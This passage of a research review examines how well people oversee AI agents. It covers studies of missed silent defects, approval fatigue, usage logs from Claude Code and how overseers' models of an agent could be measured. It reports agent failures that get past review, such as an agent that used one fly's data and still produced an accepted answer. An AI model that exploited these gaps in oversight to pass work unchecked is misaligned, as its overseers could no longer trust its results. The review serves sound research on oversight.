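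The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully participants think they evaluated the agent's work, which they rated after each task. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check the work, such as reading code, rereading the requirements or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the second round was 4.22 for the defects they fixed and 3.94 for the ones they didn't, although success varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

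These ratings may not have been too high on average. In the second round, people fixed about half of the silent defects. If they left the correct programs alone, about three quarters of the programs that had passed the checks from the start were correct when submitted. But people's confidence gave little indication of which programs were still wrong.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. An examiner could therefore learn something from a rating that is low for that engineer, but not from one that is only lower than a colleague's.

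The researchers also traced how far people got in the 43 cases where a silent defect survived:

| How far the person got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

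In one task, the agent's program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Someone who expected the agent to mishandle refunds would have known to test this.

Better expectations could have helped in at most 34 of the 43 failures, those in the first three rows of the table. In the other nine, people already had the evidence in front of them. The number could be lower than 34 because some participants may have had the right expectations and not bothered to act on them. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve more effort.

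A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Similarly, the students' estimates of an automated adviser rose and fell with its latest result. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and a failure could also make someone more attentive without changing what they expect.

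### A clearer record of the agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of people checking a computer-use agent, which operates a web browser for the user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, but only three participants noticed.

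The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly, so these people may have been wrong about which signs predict an error.

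For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface and linked each item to the relevant part of the agent's record. Participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. The new interface reduced their average time to identify a wrong answer from 271 to 230 seconds. But they were right about 37 of 48 answers with it and 35 of 48 without it, too small a difference to count as an improvement. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary one.

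With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy, and the size of the effect on confidence is very uncertain. The false confidence may have come partly from the interface, which showed a green check mark beside a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the record was wrong.

### Understanding a system and controlling it

In the study by Rismani and colleagues, people who learned how their writing assistant worked did not differ significantly from the other group in how often they asked for suggestions, accepted them or gave instructions, or in how much they edited the suggestions or wrote on their own. The researchers had expected the first group to control the assistant more actively. They had planned the sample size to detect a large effect, so they could have missed a moderate one. In interviews, people in both groups said they chose suggestions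 that sounded like their own writing or suited the sentence.

The experiment provides limited evidence about overseers' models because its test of understanding did not cover how often the assistant's suggestions contained errors. The researchers had planted errors in two out of every five suggestions, but the test covered matters such as whether the assistant filters its suggestions before showing them. A participant could answer every question correctly and still expect suggestions without errors. The researchers could have measured that expectation directly by asking participants how many of the next five suggestions would contain a mistake.

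### Shortcuts in everyday oversight

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They mostly reviewed its finished code, using four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
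- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and code for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when it used a language or library they didn't know.

Each shortcut depends on a prediction that an examiner could test, such as how often the agent departs from its plan. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and had more confidence in the result when they agreed. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If they make the same mistakes, both will be wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement is no evidence that the result is correct.

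Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since there is more material than anyone can review in full. A developer may rely on the plan while knowing it is an imperfect guide, so relying on it doesn't by itself show what they believe.

Overseers who take the shortcut of checking only an agent's result can also form a wrong belief about the agent. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory that tested agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The scientists thought the agent had succeeded until they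 went through its steps.

If they had counted only right answers, this run would have made the agent look more reliable than it was. But reading every step is seldom practical. Passi and Singh cite a case in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

Overseers can find an error much faster if they know which errors are likely. The same laboratory worried about agents that move data between two programming languages, one counting from zero and the other from one. An agent that overlooks this difference shifts every label by one video frame, and the resulting graph can still look normal. A scientist who expects this mistake can check the frame numbers without reading the whole record.

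### Approvals and interruptions in usage logs

Agent developers have far larger records of oversight than any laboratory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic attributes the increase to people no longer approving each action and instead stepping in when something goes wrong. Part of the increase may come from users turning off the approval prompts, since they can then stop an action only by interrupting. Users who found the agent unreliable may also have left before their 750th session,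 so the experienced group may have trusted it more from the start.

Many interruptions have little to do with an expected error. In Anthropic's analysis, its AI model Claude classified 32% as supplying missing technical context or corrections. It attributed another 17% to the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% to the user wanting to take the next step themselves.

The closest evidence on the effect of new models is the length of the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases. Users may have revised their expectations gradually after each release, but the same pattern would appear if they took on more ambitious projects or if the software around the model steadily improved.

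Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they may have had less to correct. To measure how fast people revise their expectations, a developer would need to follow the same users on similar tasks before and after a release.

### Why people approve a dangerous command

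Frequent prompts can also cause what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they expect it to fail.

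For the same report, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to support a product that checks commands automatically and that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so some may have assumed that nothing valuable could be lost and been less careful than they would be with their own files.

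The decline over a session could be due to fatigue or to learning. Suppose a tester starts out expecting one prompt in ten to be dangerous, and holds that estimate as firmly as if they had seen ten prompts. After 50 harmless prompts, they should expect only one in 60 to be dangerous. Reading less carefully would then be a reasonable response to the evidence, even though it makes them more likely to miss a dangerous command.

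### What a rising approval rate could mean

The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. That figure and the later 97% may not measure the same thing, so the difference between them is not firm evidence of a trend. But suppose one engineer's approval rate did rise from 93% to 97%. At least three explanations would fit:

| Explanation | Bad commands per 100 | Bad commands refused | Safe commands refused |
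|---|---|---|---|
| The agent got better | Falls from 7 to 3 | All of them, before and after | None |
| The engineer learned which commands are safe | Stays at 3 | All of them, before and after | Falls from 4 to 0 |
| The engineer became complacent | Stays at 7 | Falls from 7 to 3 | None |

In each case the engineer used to refuse seven commands in 100 and now refuses three, so the approval log looks the same. An examiner can detect complacency by auditing commands the engineer approved after the approval rate rose. If the engineer has become complacent, 4 of every 97 approved commands are bad, and a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one. In the other two cases, none of the approved commands are bad. Auditing the earlier refusals would distinguish those two cases, because only an engineer who has since learned would have refused safe commands.

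As with skipped reviews, a forecast would help tell whether a complacent engineer is just tired of the prompts or wrongly believes that the agent has improved.

Changes in settings can also distort the approval rate. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). If an engineer exempts all routine commands, the remaining prompts will be for riskier ones, so the approval rate could fall even though the engineer trusts the agent more.

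### Signals an oversight interface already holds

Approvals are only one of the signals that an examiner could take from an ordinary interface. Each could reflect what an engineer expects of the agent, but each has other possible causes:

| Signal | Belief it could bear on | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and refusals | How often this kind of action goes wrong | Fatigue, a deadline, low stakes, a company rule |
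| Time spent reading | Which parts of the work are likely to contain errors | Unfamiliar code, curiosity, distraction |
| Tests run | What kind of fault the agent tends to make | Habit, a required procedure, not knowing how to write a better test |
| Interruptions | Whether the agent is going wrong and will fail to recover | A slow agent, changed requirements, wanting to do the next step oneself |
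| Edits to instructions | Which failures are likely to happen again | Company policy, a copied template, a new project |

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but the longer time includes the work of fixing the defect. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they fixed it (62% against 43%), which may mean that they were reading or thinking. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish tasks where they fixed the defect from tasks where they missed it.

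People also read an agent's record for reasons other than doubt. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), users of a coding agent read only parts of its record, often to answer specific questions. Some inspected it frequently to keep a stronger sense of control. People who read for control might read just as much after the agent improved.

Edits to instructions are probably the most specific signal, because an engineer can use them to name the failure they expect. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another had barely touched the settings, which could mean they trusted the agent or just hadn't explored the settings. An old instruction is weaker evidence than a new one, since keeping it takes no effort. An engineer may leave in a warning about database changes long after they have stopped expecting errors there.

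An examiner can learn more from the signals by comparing how the same engineer treats different kinds of work. If the engineer spends as long on routine edits as on database changes and runs the same generic test on both, they may not know that the agent's errors are concentrated in database changes. The examiner could then ask the engineer for forecasts on a few changes of each kind, as with the alarms from an automatic monitor.

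### Workload, incentives and missing evidence

Correcting an overseer's mistaken understanding of an AI would achieve little if oversight fails mainly for other reasons. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that long use of agents erodes the attention and skills needed to supervise them. Passi and Singh list four requirements for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. An accurate understanding of the AI meets only part of the first. They recommend that organisations give overseers time, training and the authority to stop an agent.

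Some overseers already know what could go wrong. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents and found that 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review, yet 11 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* described their own lack of checking as a problem of discipline, not awareness. Programming skill also mattered in the experiment, where beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

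But the same experiment gives some reason to think expectations matter. After the first round, participants saw which of their programs had failed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely than before to add checks of their own, but the checks more often led them to recognise the defect. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but it occurred without a lighter workload or a new source of evidence.

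A heavy workload can also make an accurate model more valuable. Suppose the engineer in the running example has time to review only 20 of every 100 changes. The agent makes about ten errors in those 100 changes, 9.2 of them in the 20 database changes and 0.8 in the 80 routine edits. If reviews catch every error, this is how many the engineer would catch on average:

| How the engineer chooses what to review | With time for 20 reviews | With time for 40 reviews |
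|---|---|---|
| Database changes first | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| At random | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Routine edits first | 0.2 | 0.4 |

An engineer who trusts the agent where it makes errors and distrusts it where it is reliable catches only 0.2 more errors when given twice as long for reviews, but 9 more when their model of the agent is corrected. Even if the engineer lacks skill and spots only half of the errors in the changes they open, correcting their model raises the number caught from 0.1 to 4.6.

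The argument about workload and incentives is strongest when people have no time or reason to check anything. An engineer who approves every change unread will catch nothing, however accurate their model of the agent is. Missing evidence is a similar obstacle. The biologists could not have discovered the agent's shortcut from its answer alone, even if they had suspected one.

An employer could find out whether an engineer lacks time or doesn't know where the agent makes errors by setting aside time for reviews and letting the engineer choose what to open. If the engineer goes straight to the database changes, they probably gave the earlier approvals because they were short of time. If they spend the time on routine edits, more time will not help until someone shows them where the errors occur.
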